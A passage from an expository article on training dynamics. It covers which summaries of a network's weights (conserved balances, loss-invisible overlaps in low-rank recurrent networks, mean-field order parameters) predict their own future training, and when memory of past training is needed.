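This is a limitation of the predictor, and a larger set of models would close the gap, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has to use the smaller set. The limitation also makes experiments harder to interpret. If a model predicts better after receiving the history, the present variables may have lacked the information or held it in a form the model couldn't use, and the improvement alone doesn't show which. Nearly all practical tests have this ambiguity, because Shannon's measure is very hard to estimate for many variables. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if V is not too complex.

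### Variables that the record does not reveal

Shalizi and Moore's procedure refines a description using its own past, and stops when that past adds no more information. For the coin chain it stops immediately, without supplying the missing bit. Some summaries of small neural networks pose a similar problem because they include loss-invisible variables, which do not affect what the network currently computes but do affect what it learns next.

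Rosas and colleagues instead group the full states by the probabilities they give for future readings. If X has the Markov property, the resulting class is a function of the present state and predicts the readings as well as X does, so a sufficient present variable always exists. Finding it, however, requires access to the full state or to an input log that reflects it, and an observer who has only the coarse record may have no sign that anything is missing.

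### A different description

Pressure, volume and temperature are not enough to predict how a glass will behave. Adding the size of its slow part gives a better description, but the original three variables are still insufficient on their own. Shalizi and Moore accept this. On their account, the observer chooses the starting variables, and only the refinement is a fact about the system. When judging a particular kind of description, it matters whether the added variable is of the same kind. Another thermodynamic quantity would extend the thermodynamic description of the glass, whereas a list of molecular positions would replace it with a molecular one.

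The added variable must also be predicted, which may take further variables. Suppose two full states, a and b, both give the reading A. From a the system always moves to c, and from b it moves to d or e with equal odds. All three also give the reading A, but the next reading is A or B with equal odds after c, always A after d, and always B after e. If the system's later course is the same in every case, a and b give identical odds for all future readings, so an observer can predict the readings without telling a and b apart. But once the observer adds a variable that distinguishes c, d and e, predicting that variable requires telling a from b. The observer may have to keep adding variables in this way, in the worst case until they specify the full state.

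### When a log is cheaper than a measurement

Even if a sufficient variable exists, recording the history may be easier than measuring that variable. This is clearest when measurement disturbs the system, as with relays that can be read only by flipping them. A short history can also determine a large state. The saturation and two turning points that identified the positions of ten relays would also identify the positions of a million, given a list of their thresholds. A simulation's program, inputs and random seed can determine billions of numbers in its present state, although recovering them may mean running the whole simulation again.

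How far back a log must go depends on how the memory fades. With the kernel 0.5e^(−ct), the past older than 4.6/c carries 1% of the total weight. This cutoff is about half a time unit for c = 10 and 46 time units for c = 0.1. The Markovian embedding described earlier could replace either log with one running variable. A magnet's log must reach back to the last field strong enough to erase the effects of all earlier fields, and a single missing turning point can make every later prediction wrong until the next such field.

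Using history also requires a log of it. An observer can measure a variable in a sample of unknown origin, but cannot go back and record the fields the sample was exposed to. Without records, the usual way to put a magnet in a known state is to saturate it, which destroys the arrangement that its past fields produced.

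## In small networks, which summaries predict their own training?

Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights without changing them, whereas an experimenter has to disturb a magnet to find the states of its relays. For networks small enough to solve by hand, we can work out exactly which present variables a summary needs to predict its own training, and how closely those variables are related to the training history.

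### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, f(x) = abx. Its behaviour depends only on the product w = ab, so w is the obvious summary. Suppose training uses a single example with input 1 and target y, and the loss is (y − w)²/2. Theorists simplify gradient descent by letting the steps become so small that the weights move continuously, a limit they call gradient flow. The slope of the loss is −(y − w)b with respect to a and −(y − w)a with respect to b, so

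a′ = (y − w)b and b′ = (y − w)a.

The rate of change of the product is a′b + ab′, which gives

w′ = (a² + b²)(y − w).

The first section showed that two units with the same product can differ in a² + b² and so learn at different speeds. Here are two networks of this kind:

| | Balanced network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights a and b | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 |
| Product w | 1 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 2 | 16.06 |
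| a² − b² | 0 | 15.94 |
| Time for w to rise from 1 to 1.5, target 2 | 0.27 | 0.043 |
| Value that w approaches, target −1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row shows that w can fail to predict even where training ends. In the balanced network, a and b stay equal, so their product cannot become negative. With a target of −1, its w falls towards 0 but never below it, while the lopsided network reaches the target.

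The quantity that separates the two networks is d = a² − b². Its rate of change is 2aa′ − 2bb′, and both terms equal 2ab(y − w), so d never changes. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the equation for w becomes

w′ = √(d² + 4w²) (y − w).

Given the target, the pair (w, d) is a closed description. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, derive the same equation for any smooth loss, with minus the slope of the loss in place of y − w.

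The starting weights determine d, which stays constant, so someone who knows w and the starting weights can predict the rest of the run. So can someone who has watched w move, because dividing w′ by y − w gives a² + b². But w stops moving when it reaches the target, and further readings then give no information about d. If the target later changes from 2 to 3, w starts to rise at a rate of 4 in the balanced network and 16.4 in the lopsided one.

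The training targets, however, do not affect d. If the lopsided network is trained to a target of 5 and then back to 2, it ends with the same a and b as a copy trained directly to 2, because w and d together determine both weights. A hidden variable like d can therefore affect all later learning even though it depends only on the initial weights and not on the training so far.

With several inputs, the hidden variable also affects the path the network's function takes during training. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study a network with a list b of input weights and a single output weight a, so the product ab, also a list, determines its behaviour. When both layers have the same learning rate, a² minus the sum of the squared input weights stays constant. If a is much larger than the input weights, the product quickly turns to the right direction and then adjusts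 its length. If a is much smaller, the length adjusts first and the direction turns slowly. Networks that start with the same product can therefore pass through different functions on the way to the same solution.

### How the record of the starting weights fades

Real training departs from gradient flow in ways that change d. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at a steady rate k. This adds −ka to a′ and −kb to b′, so d′ = −2kd and

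d(t) = d(0) e^(−2kt).

With k = 0.01, d halves about every 35 units of time and falls to 1% of its starting value after about 230. The pair (w, d) still predicts its own future, but the starting weights matter less and less, as with the fading kernels of the third section. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) shows that, in general, the quantities that stay constant under weight decay are the ones that stay constant without it, computed on weights scaled up by e^(kt) to undo the shrinkage. Since d consists of squared weights, e^(2kt)·d stays constant.

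Steps of finite size also reduce d. Write e for the gap y − w and η for the learning rate. One step changes a to a + ηeb and b to b + ηea. The terms in ηe cancel in the difference of squares, which leaves

new d = d(1 − η²e²).

Without noise, e soon approaches zero and d hardly changes. With η = 0.01 and a target of 2, the lopsided network loses less than a tenth of a percent of its d. If the targets are noisy, e keeps fluctuating, and if the average of e² stays at 1, d halves about every 6,900 steps. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that noise similarly pushes two sets of weights towards an approximate balance in networks where one set can grow while the other shrinks without affecting the output. Even slight noise eventually has a large effect.

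*Noether* (2021) shows that with momentum, the combination that stays constant includes the accelerations of the weights, so balance holds only approximately. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) treats weight decay, momentum, noisy gradients and finite steps together. Its formulas for how quantities like d drift agreed closely with the training of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. In ordinary training, then, these quantities change slowly and follow their own equations.

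### Several inputs and outputs

A deep linear network passes its input through a chain of weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, with no nonlinear rule between them. The chain computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of the chain, but it learns differently. Each hidden layer has its own version of d. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, states the law that under gradient flow the matrix

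WᵢWᵢᵀ − Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁

keeps its starting value, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Its diagonal has one entry for each hidden unit, equal to the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Theorists call the layers balanced when the whole matrix is zero. *Noether* credits the first proof to Arora and colleagues in 2018. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that the conservation laws already in the literature are complete, so there are no further independent ones to find.

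In the two-weight network, d supplied exactly what w lacked. With more inputs and outputs, the conserved quantities usually supply too little. Consider two networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, each of which copies its inputs to its outputs:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copier I | input 1 with weight 0.5, output 1 with weight 2 | input 2 with weight 2, output 2 with weight 0.5 |
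| Copier II | input 2 with weight 0.5, output 2 with weight 2 | input 1 with weight 2, output 1 with weight 0.5 |

All other weights are zero. Both copiers have the same product matrix and the same conserved matrix, which has −3.75 for unit 1, 3.75 for unit 2 and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the training data require a new link from input 2 to output 1. How fast the link forms depends on the squared weights from input 2 plus the squared weights to output 1. This sum is 4 + 4 = 8 in Copier I and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in Copier II. Copier I therefore initially learns the link sixteen times faster, although the two copiers have the same behaviour and the same conserved quantities.

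Marcotte and colleagues prove that the product of two full-rank weight matrices predicts its own training if the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity, which means that every hidden unit has the same difference and the off-diagonal entries are zero. The copiers violate this condition. Marcotte and colleagues also show that, when the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output layers, networks that violate the condition lack a strong form of this property, which requires a single equation to work even for losses with kinks. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, extends the analysis to wider hidden layers and smooth losses. Except with one input and one output, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of giving a product that predicts its own training. This is a single-author preprint,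 and Tao states that AI tools helped to develop the proofs and that the tools' checks do not amount to verification by human experts. The result concerns exact prediction, so the product might still be a good approximate summary.

*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) shows that the training of a two-layer linear network closes on a larger summary, the covariance matrix of its weights. This matrix contains the product and two other blocks, which hold the sums of squares and cross-products of the input weights and of the output weights. For two inputs and two outputs it has ten distinct entries, whether the hidden layer has two units or a million. With momentum, the summary must also include velocities.

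For rectified linear units, Marcotte and colleagues choose a more detailed summary, which lists the product of every incoming weight with every outgoing weight for each hidden unit. Together with the conserved quantities, this summary determines the weights for any starting weights without zeros, so it is closed. But it is not small, since a unit with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 110 weights and 1,000 products, only 109 of which can vary independently. The summary closes because the one number it leaves out per unit never changes under gradient flow.

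### A recurrent network in ten numbers

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found a small closed summary for a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other so that its activity develops over time. The network has N units, with activity h, an input x and an output ŷ. Four lists of N weights each define it:

h′ = −h + (1/N) u (v·h) + m x, and ŷ = (1/N) z·h.

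The list m feeds the input to the units, and z reads off the output. The list v combines the units' activity into one number, which u feeds back to all the units. Each of the N² connections between units is the product of one entry of u and one entry of v, so the full table of connections is a rank-one matrix.

Write ⟨v,m⟩ for the overlap of v and m, which is the sum of the products of their entries divided by N. If the network starts at rest, its activity is always some amount p of m plus some amount q of u, since nothing pushes it in any other direction. Substituting h = pm + qu gives

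p′ = −p + x
q′ = −q + ⟨v,m⟩p + ⟨v,u⟩q
ŷ = ⟨z,m⟩p + ⟨z,u⟩q.

The output therefore depends on the weights only through four overlaps, ⟨z,m⟩, ⟨z,u⟩, ⟨v,m⟩ and ⟨v,u⟩. Ger and Barak call them loss-visible because they determine the loss on any task. They correspond to w in the two-weight network.

To see how training changes an overlap, write g_zm for the slope of the loss with respect to ⟨z,m⟩, and likewise for the others. Under gradient flow, and leaving out a constant factor that only sets the speed,

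⟨z,m⟩′ = −(⟨m,m⟩ + ⟨z,z⟩) g_zm − ⟨m,u⟩ g_zu − ⟨z,v⟩ g_vm.

The first term has the same form as (a² + b²)(y − w), with the squared lengths of m and z in place of a² and b². The others arise because the overlaps share lists. Changing z to raise ⟨z,m⟩ also raises ⟨z,u⟩ if m and u point in similar directions, and ⟨m,u⟩ measures how far they do. The four equations together read

visible overlaps′ = −G × slopes,

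where G is a four-by-four matrix. Its entries contain six quantities that have no effect on the output: the four squared lengths, ⟨m,u⟩ and ⟨z,v⟩. Ger and Barak call these loss-invisible.

The six invisible quantities also change during training, but their equations involve no further quantities. For example, ⟨m,m⟩′ = −2(⟨z,m⟩ g_zm + ⟨v,m⟩ g_vm), which contains only visible overlaps and slopes. Four lists have six pairs and four squared lengths, so these ten numbers include every overlap, and they form a closed description. Two networks with the same ten overlaps learn every task in the same way. The overlaps thus group weights by their future, much as causal states group pasts by theirs. They also correspond to the ten distinct entries of Zhang and Peyré's covariance matrix for two inputs and two outputs, because here too the loss depends on the product of two matrices, one made of z and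 v and the other of m and u.

Ger and Barak checked the equations on a network of 500 units with random starting weights. They trained it to respond to a brief pulse with an output that starts at 1 and decays at a rate of 0.2. The loss in the full simulation, with its 2,000 weights, matched the loss from the ten equations. When they instead minimised the loss by adjusting the four visible overlaps directly, as if these were the weights, they obtained a different loss curve.

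How well the four visible overlaps predict their own training without the other six depends on the starting weights. If the entries of all four lists come from the same random distribution, the squared lengths are nearly equal and ⟨m,u⟩ and ⟨z,v⟩ are nearly zero. G is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and in Ger and Barak's simulation the visible overlaps followed the path of direct minimisation at a different speed. When they started with m and u pointing in similar directions, the path changed but the end point did not. When they made u much longer than v, the end point changed too. This is possible because the task fixes ⟨z,m⟩ at 1, ⟨v,u⟩ at 0.8 and the product of ⟨z,u⟩ and ⟨v,m⟩ at 0.8, but does not fix ⟨z,u⟩ and ⟨v,m⟩ individually.

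### Two networks that differ only in how they learn

To show what the invisible overlaps do, Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones, including ⟨m,u⟩ and the squared length of u. The two networks gave the same outputs, even with noise added to the inputs. Once training on the filter task began, their outputs diverged. One network's loss hit a plateau for a while, and the other's fell without one. The ten equations predicted both curves.

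The visible overlaps fix the response to every input, so no test of the networks' present behaviour could have told them apart. Training reveals the difference because the invisible overlaps affect how far each weight moves. Ger and Barak suggest that neuroscientists could likewise detect differences between circuits that don't show in an animal's behaviour by watching how the animal learns. Learning changes the circuit being studied, although a researcher with a saved network can train a copy.

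### Does returning to an old task restore the hidden variables?

The invisible overlaps affect later learning, and they may also record earlier learning. Ger and Barak tested this by training a linear network on task A, then on task B, and then on A again. Both tasks were filters, with decay rates of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. Many combinations of invisible overlaps are compatible with solving A, so the network could have ended up with a different one after retraining.

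Under plain gradient descent it did not. All ten overlaps returned to the values they had at the end of the first period on A, so nothing in them showed that the network had ever learned B. Ger and Barak trace this to a conservation law of the kind described above. The N-by-N matrix

K = zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ

keeps its starting value under gradient flow, and they argue that the invisible overlaps must therefore return whenever the visible ones do.

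This is too strong as a general claim, because Copiers I and II have the same product and the same conserved matrix but different hidden entries. The paper's appendix gives a more careful argument. K puts only four constraints on the ten overlaps, so two numbers can still vary once the four visible overlaps are fixed. For those two, the appendix uses a symmetry of the filter task, in which only the product of ⟨z,u⟩ and ⟨v,m⟩ matters. If Tao's classification is correct, recovery is not possible in general, because in a linear network of this form with random starting weights, two different smooth losses can lead from the same start to the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones, even under exact gradient flow. Similarly, a driver can shift a car sideways by steering while going forwards and then back, although the car never rolls sideways.

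Departures from gradient flow let the invisible overlaps change more freely. After the second period on A, Ger and Barak added random noise to the targets and kept training on the same task. The entries of K began to drift and the squared length of u fell, while the network continued to solve the task. The visible overlaps ⟨z,u⟩ and ⟨v,m⟩ moved towards each other, which is compatible with solving the task as long as their product stays the same. Noisy targets have a similar effect on d in the two-weight network, where they wear away the imbalance left by the starting weights. The drift therefore erases the record of the starting weights but leaves some trace of how long the noisy training lasted. It does not necessarily show which tasks came earlier.

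Ger and Barak repeated the sequence of tasks with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam scales each weight's step separately, which breaks the conservation of K. When the network returned to task A, the invisible overlaps settled at new values, which this time did depend on the training in between.

### A nonlinear network that keeps a trace of its first task

A linear network can't do some simple things, such as hold one of two stable outputs until a pulse tells it to switch. Ger and Barak therefore extended the theory to units with a smooth saturating response, the error function. The more active such units are, the less they respond to a further push. Ger and Barak assume that N is very large and that the entries of the four lists follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The average responsiveness of the units is then

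(1 + πΔ/2)^(−1/2), where Δ = ⟨m,m⟩p² + ⟨u,u⟩q² + 2⟨m,u⟩pq

is the variance of their activity. Three overlaps that had no effect on a linear network's output now affect it through Δ, which moves the boundary between the visible and the invisible:

| | Loss-visible | Loss-invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ⟨z,m⟩, ⟨z,u⟩, ⟨v,m⟩, ⟨v,u⟩ | ⟨m,u⟩, ⟨z,v⟩, ⟨m,m⟩, ⟨u,u⟩, ⟨v,v⟩, ⟨z,z⟩ |
| Nonlinear | ⟨z,m⟩, ⟨z,u⟩, ⟨v,m⟩, ⟨v,u⟩, ⟨m,u⟩, ⟨m,m⟩, ⟨u,u⟩ | ⟨z,v⟩, ⟨v,v⟩, ⟨z,z⟩ |

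The ten overlaps still form a closed description, but gradient flow no longer conserves K, because the proof requires the loss to depend only on overlaps of z or v with m or u.

Ger and Barak then asked whether a network's first task could be inferred from its overlaps. They prepared ten pairs of networks, and the two networks in each pair started with identical overlaps. One learned to hold its output between pulses, and the other learned to add up noisy evidence. Then both learned to imitate the same fixed teacher network. By the end, the visible overlaps of the two networks had converged to the same values, but their invisible overlaps still differed.

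Ger and Barak used logistic regression to predict from each network's overlaps which task it had learned first. With exact values, the classifier succeeded using either the visible or the invisible overlaps, because training had stopped slightly short of convergence and left tiny differences in the visible ones. After they added a little noise, it still succeeded with the invisible overlaps but did no better than chance with the visible ones. G depends on all three invisible overlaps, so the twins should also learn a further task differently, even though they now behave alike.

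The experiment used only 20 networks and two possible histories. In each of 50 random splits, 16 networks were used to fit the classifier and four to test it. Ger and Barak ran the ten overlap equations instead of training full networks, so the Gaussian assumption was guaranteed to hold. The result shows that a nonlinear network obeying these equations can keep a trace of its training that isn't visible in its behaviour. The experiment didn't test how much of a longer history would survive, or whether full networks trained in the usual way keep a trace of their history in these three numbers.

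### Where the reduction stops working

The Gaussian assumption is an approximation even where the theory works, because training does not strictly preserve it. In a network of 1,000 units with a learning rate of 0.05, Ger and Barak found that the weights stayed close to Gaussian and the equations matched the simulation. With a learning rate ten times larger, or with Adam, the weights did not stay close to Gaussian and the equations no longer predicted the network's output. The ten overlaps were no longer a sufficient summary, because other details of the weight distribution also mattered.

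Ger and Barak also train the lists u and v directly, which keeps the connections at rank one. Many researchers train a recurrent network's whole table of connections instead, or add a large random part to it, and the theory does not yet cover either practice. It does extend to higher ranks. A linear network of rank two has two lists in place of u and two in place of v, which gives 21 overlaps, nine visible and twelve invisible. The equations again matched a full simulation of this network.

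A network of rank r with one input and one output has (2r + 2)(2r + 3)/2 overlaps, regardless of how many units it has. A large network of low rank therefore has far fewer overlaps than weights. At rank 100 there are 20,503 overlaps. A network of 500 units at full rank has 502,503, slightly more than the 501,000 weights they are meant to summarise.

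## Do the averages that describe very wide networks need memory?

A few averages over all the weights, called order parameters, may describe a large network even when a list of every overlap would be too long to be useful. In a large network, an order parameter takes nearly the same value in every run with the same settings, because the random differences between individual weights cancel out. Theorists can therefore write deterministic equations for it. Whether those equations need memory depends largely on whether training reuses examples.

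### Why the loss alone is not enough

The most familiar average is the loss. Suppose a network's loss is the sum of two parts, which theorists call modes, and training shrinks one at a rate of 2 and the other at a rate of 0.02. Modes with unequal rates appear when some directions in the inputs vary more than others. If the parts now stand at a and b, the loss after a time t is

a e^(−2t) + b e^(−0.02t).

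Suppose two runs each have a loss of 1. One has 0.9 of it in the fast mode and 0.1 in the slow mode, and the other has the reverse. One unit of time later, their losses are about 0.22 and 0.90, so the present loss alone isn't enough to predict the later one. An earlier reading helps because it distinguishes the runs, whose losses one unit of time ago were about 6.75 and 1.66.

Measuring either mode now would also be enough, as would measuring the current slope of the loss curve, −(2a + 0.02b). With a thousand modes, an observer would need a thousand such numbers or a long stretch of the curve.

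### Fresh examples

Theorists often study learning by training a student network to imitate a fixed teacher network that labels random inputs. In the simplest case, each network has d weights, w for the student and B for the teacher. For an input x, whose entries are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the student outputs w·x/√d and the teacher outputs B·x/√d. Two order parameters describe the student: its overlap with the teacher, m = w·B/d, and its mean squared weight, q = w·w/d. If the teacher's mean squared weight is 1, the student's test error, meaning its average squared error on new inputs, is q − 2m + 1.

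Let e be the student's error on one example. A training step changes w by −(η/√d)ex. The overlap m then changes by −(η/d)e(B·x/√d), and q changes by −(2η/d)e(w·x/√d) + (η²/d)e², since x·x is close to d. Each change is tiny, and over d steps the random parts average out. The averages depend on the two outputs, w·x/√d and B·x/√d. If the student has never seen x, then x is independent of w, and the outputs are Gaussian with variances q and 1 and covariance m. The averages therefore depend only on m and q. Counting d steps as one unit of time gives

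m′ = η(1 − m)
q′ = 2η(m − q) + η²(q − 2m + 1).

The pair (m, q) is a closed description. In this example, all input directions vary equally, so there is only one mode and the test error shrinks at the rate η(2 − η). The test error is therefore closed on its own too.

Saad and Solla did this for two-layer networks in *Exact solution for on-line learning in multilayer neural networks* (1995). Their order parameters are the overlaps of every student unit with every other student unit and with every teacher unit. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* derives the equations from the change in each overlap, as above. The supplement to *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) contains a proof that they are exact in the limit of large d. They are also a good guide at moderate sizes, and agreed well with a single run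 with 784 inputs in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019). Like the ten equations for a low-rank recurrent network, they depend only on the present overlaps.

### Why reusing examples matters

Training that uses each example once is called one-pass or online learning. Multi-pass training reuses examples, and the weights already depend on an example when it is reused.

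The step above changes the student's output on x by −ηe, since x·x is close to d. With η = 0.5, this halves the error on that example, while the output on an unrelated input changes by only about ηe/√d. If the same example returns many steps later, its error depends on how much of the correction remains after the steps in between, which neither m nor q records.

Two students with the same order parameters can therefore learn differently. Suppose one student has 1,000 weights, all starting at zero, and trains on 500 examples with exact labels until it fits them all. Every step moves the weights along some combination of the examples, so the student learns only the part of the teacher that lies in those 500 directions, and both m and q end close to 0.5. A second student is not trained on the examples. Each of its weights is half the teacher's corresponding weight plus a random number, scaled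 so that m and q are again 0.5.

| | Student that has fitted the examples | Student that has not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared weight q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error on the 500 examples | 0 | 0.5 |
| Test error after long training on them | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the next examples were all new, the two students would follow the same learning curve.

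The current error on the 500 examples is an extra variable that distinguishes these students, but it is not enough in general. Random examples cover some directions more thoroughly than others, so this error is a sum of many modes that change at different rates. Two students could have the same total error, divided differently among the modes.

### An equation for a single weight

Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets, replaces the equations for all the weights with an equation for one typical weight. *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model* (Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues, 2017) gives one derivation that starts by adding a single new weight to a very large system. The new weight slightly changes how every other variable moves, and these small changes affect the new weight in turn. Since the new weight is no different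 from the others, its equation holds for a typical weight.

In a network with d weights and a fixed set of examples, a weight's value at time s slightly changes the score on each example, which changes later gradients. The effect on the same weight's later gradients through one example is of order 1/d, but the number of examples is proportional to d, so the total effect, which is the memory, doesn't vanish as d grows. The other weights' influences have random signs and add up to noise.

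Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, applied the method to a single-layer network that sorts points into two classes. In the simpler of their two problems, the points form two clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin, with a spread set by Δ. Here m is the overlap of the weights with the direction that joins the centres. The fraction of new points the network mislabels is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds m/√(Δq). With Δ = 0.5 and m = 1, this is 7.9% for q = 1 and 15.9% for q = 2. So m and q determine present test performance, but their future requires the equation for a typical weight w:

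w′(t) = −(λ + λ̂(t)) w(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,s) [w(s) − m(s)h₀] ds + ξ(t) + h₀[λ̂(t)m(t) − μ(t)].

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and h₀ is a fixed random number representing the weight's share of the direction to be learned. The overlap m obeys m′ = −λm − μ, where μ(t) is the average effect of the examples on m. λ̂(t) acts as additional weight decay, which the examples produce even when λ is zero.

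The response kernel M_R(t,s) gives the effect of the weight's value at time s on its rate of change at time t. It measures how much the slope of the loss on a typical example at time t changes if one shifts the network's score on that example at time s. The last new term, ξ(t), is Gaussian noise. Its correlation between times t and s is proportional to the average product of the loss slopes on one example at those times. Physicists call such noise coloured, as opposed to white noise, whose values at different times are unrelated. Like the Mori-Zwanzig identity, the equation has an instantaneous part, an integral over the past, and noise.

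The functions in the equation are averages over the process that the equation describes. To solve it, Mignacco and colleagues guess the functions, simulate many sample paths, compute new averages from the paths and repeat until the functions stop changing.

If every example were new, the same example would never contribute at two times, so M_R would be zero and the noise would be white. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, work out this case for gradient descent that draws a completely new data set at each step. A typical weight then obeys

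wₜ₊₁ = (1 − γₜαkₜ)wₜ + γₜuₜ,

where γₜ is the learning rate, α is the number of examples per weight, kₜ is the average curvature of the loss and uₜ is noise independent of earlier steps. This equation has no memory.

### A summary with two times

Two functions summarise the multi-pass theory. The correlation function C(t,s) = w(t)·w(s)/d compares the weights at two moments of training, and q(t) is its value at equal times, C(t,t). The response function is

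R(t,s) = (1/d) Σᵢ ∂wᵢ(t)/∂Hᵢ(s),

where Hᵢ(s) is a tiny push on weight i at time s. It gives the fraction of the push that remains at time t, averaged over the weights.

In the two-mode example, the weights approach their final values at rates of 1 and 0.01. These are half the rates at which the loss decays, because the loss depends on the square of the weights' distance from those values. If half the weights belong to each mode, the response after a time τ is ½e^(−τ) + ½e^(−0.01τ), which is 0.68 after one unit of time and still 0.18 after a hundred.

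For 200 training steps, C has 20,100 distinct values, however many weights the network has, and R has about as many. These counts grow with every step. Physicists call the equations for C and R closed because they contain no quantities outside the theory. But the present values of the order parameters are not a closed description on their own, because the equations also use earlier values.

The settings and the distribution of the starting weights determine C and R for the whole run, so the theory does not require a record of the order of the examples. In the limit, C and R are the same for nearly every run with those settings. The past matters to someone who knows only the present m and q, as in the table of two students.

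### Proofs and simulations

Mignacco and colleagues compared their equations with simulated training. For the two clouds, they used 500 weights and two examples per weight, with either all the examples active at a time or an average of 30% or 10% of them. The predicted and simulated test-error curves matched well in all three cases. For a harder problem with three clouds, they simulated networks with 500 to 10,000 weights. The curves differed slightly in the middle of training, though less in larger networks, and agreed at long times.

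Their derivation is not a proof, but Gerbelot and colleagues supplied one for training in discrete steps, including training with momentum and added noise. At each step, they divide the data matrix into two parts. One lies along the directions that earlier steps have used, and it produces the memory terms. The other is statistically equivalent to a fresh random matrix and produces the Gaussian noise. They prove that averages over the network's weights, including averages that compare a weight's values at different steps, converge to those of the one-weight process. *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (2026) gives another proof of convergence as the system grows.

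Gerbelot and colleagues assume that each batch is a fixed fraction of the data set, which is unrealistic for large data sets. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, extend the theory to small batches, for nonlinear models and repeated passes over the data. They replace the discrete steps with a continuous random process. This process does not match gradient descent exactly in the limit, but they expect it to be close when the learning rate is small relative to the batch size, and their simulations support this. As the number of examples per weight goes to infinity, each example's effect on its own later score becomes negligible, so the memory terms disappear, the noise becomes white, and their equations reduce to those of online learning.

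Researchers also use these equations to study particular models. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) reduces the training of one type of linear network to a random process for a single weight. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses two response kernels to study when networks begin to learn features.

### When the memory never fades

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, find a sharp change in how long the memory lasts. They train a linear student without weight decay on reused examples from a linear teacher, with random errors in the labels. The response to a push fades to zero when c, the number of weights per example, is below 1, but levels off at (c − 1)/c when c is above 1. With twice as many weights as examples, half of the push remains forever.

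The reason is the one that stopped the student in the table from learning the whole teacher. Gradient steps move the weights only in directions that the examples cover, and along all other directions the weights keep their starting values. Li and Goldenfeld's formulas for the final test error, including the label errors, are

D/(1 − c) for c < 1,
(c − 1)C₀/c + Dc/(c − 1) for c > 1,

where C₀ is the mean squared distance between the starting weights and the teacher's. Take D = 1 and a teacher with a mean squared weight of 1. With c = 0.5 the final error is 2, whatever the starting weights. With c = 2 it is 2.5 if the student starts at zero and 3 if its starting weights are random with variance 1. These formulas agreed closely with simulations of 1,000 examples, averaged over ten runs.

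An observer with access to the weights could measure the part that lies outside the directions of the examples and use its current value in place of this history. Weight decay would steadily shrink that part and remove the permanent memory, as it does for the imbalance d in the two-weight network.

Li and Goldenfeld argue that the lasting memory explains why networks with more weights than examples can still perform well on new inputs. In their formula, though, the starting weights can only add to the error. A larger c helps by shrinking the term that does not depend on them, which falls from 3 at c = 1.5 to about 1.1 at c = 10 because the student fits less of the label noise. Li and Goldenfeld suggest that the idea may extend to language models, but their evidence comes from linear regression.

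### Wide networks that learn features

In Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, the number of units N in each hidden layer goes to infinity, while the number of training examples and the length of training stay fixed. The order parameters are kernels, averages over the units of a layer. Writing φ(h) for the activations, the activation kernel compares example μ at time t with example α at time s:

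Φ_μα(t,s) = (1/N) φ(h_μ(t))·φ(h_α(s)).

A second kernel compares gradients in the same way. With 10 examples and 200 time points, each layer's activation kernel is a table of 2,000 by 2,000 entries.

A typical unit's value before the nonlinearity is a Gaussian term plus a number γ₀ times an integral over the unit's past. As γ₀ goes to zero, the integral term disappears and the network's internal features stay as they were at the start. In this theory, then, features can change only because of the integral over the past.

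For a network with one hidden layer, this integral is only a running total of past changes. Differentiating it gives an equation that contains only present values, so the distribution of the units' weights is a closed description, although it is no longer just a few numbers. In deeper networks, the integral also contains kernels that depend on both times. The starting weight matrix between two hidden layers acts at every step of training, much as a fixed data set does, so its effects at different times are correlated.

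Bordelon and Pehlevan found that their equations predicted training over a range of widths, depths and values of γ₀. In experiments with image-recognition networks, the loss and the kernels changed in the same way at different widths when γ₀ was the same. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) applies the theory to networks with one hidden layer that learn several tasks in turn. In this setting, a kernel that compares examples from different tasks governs how much the network forgets.

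### What the limits assume

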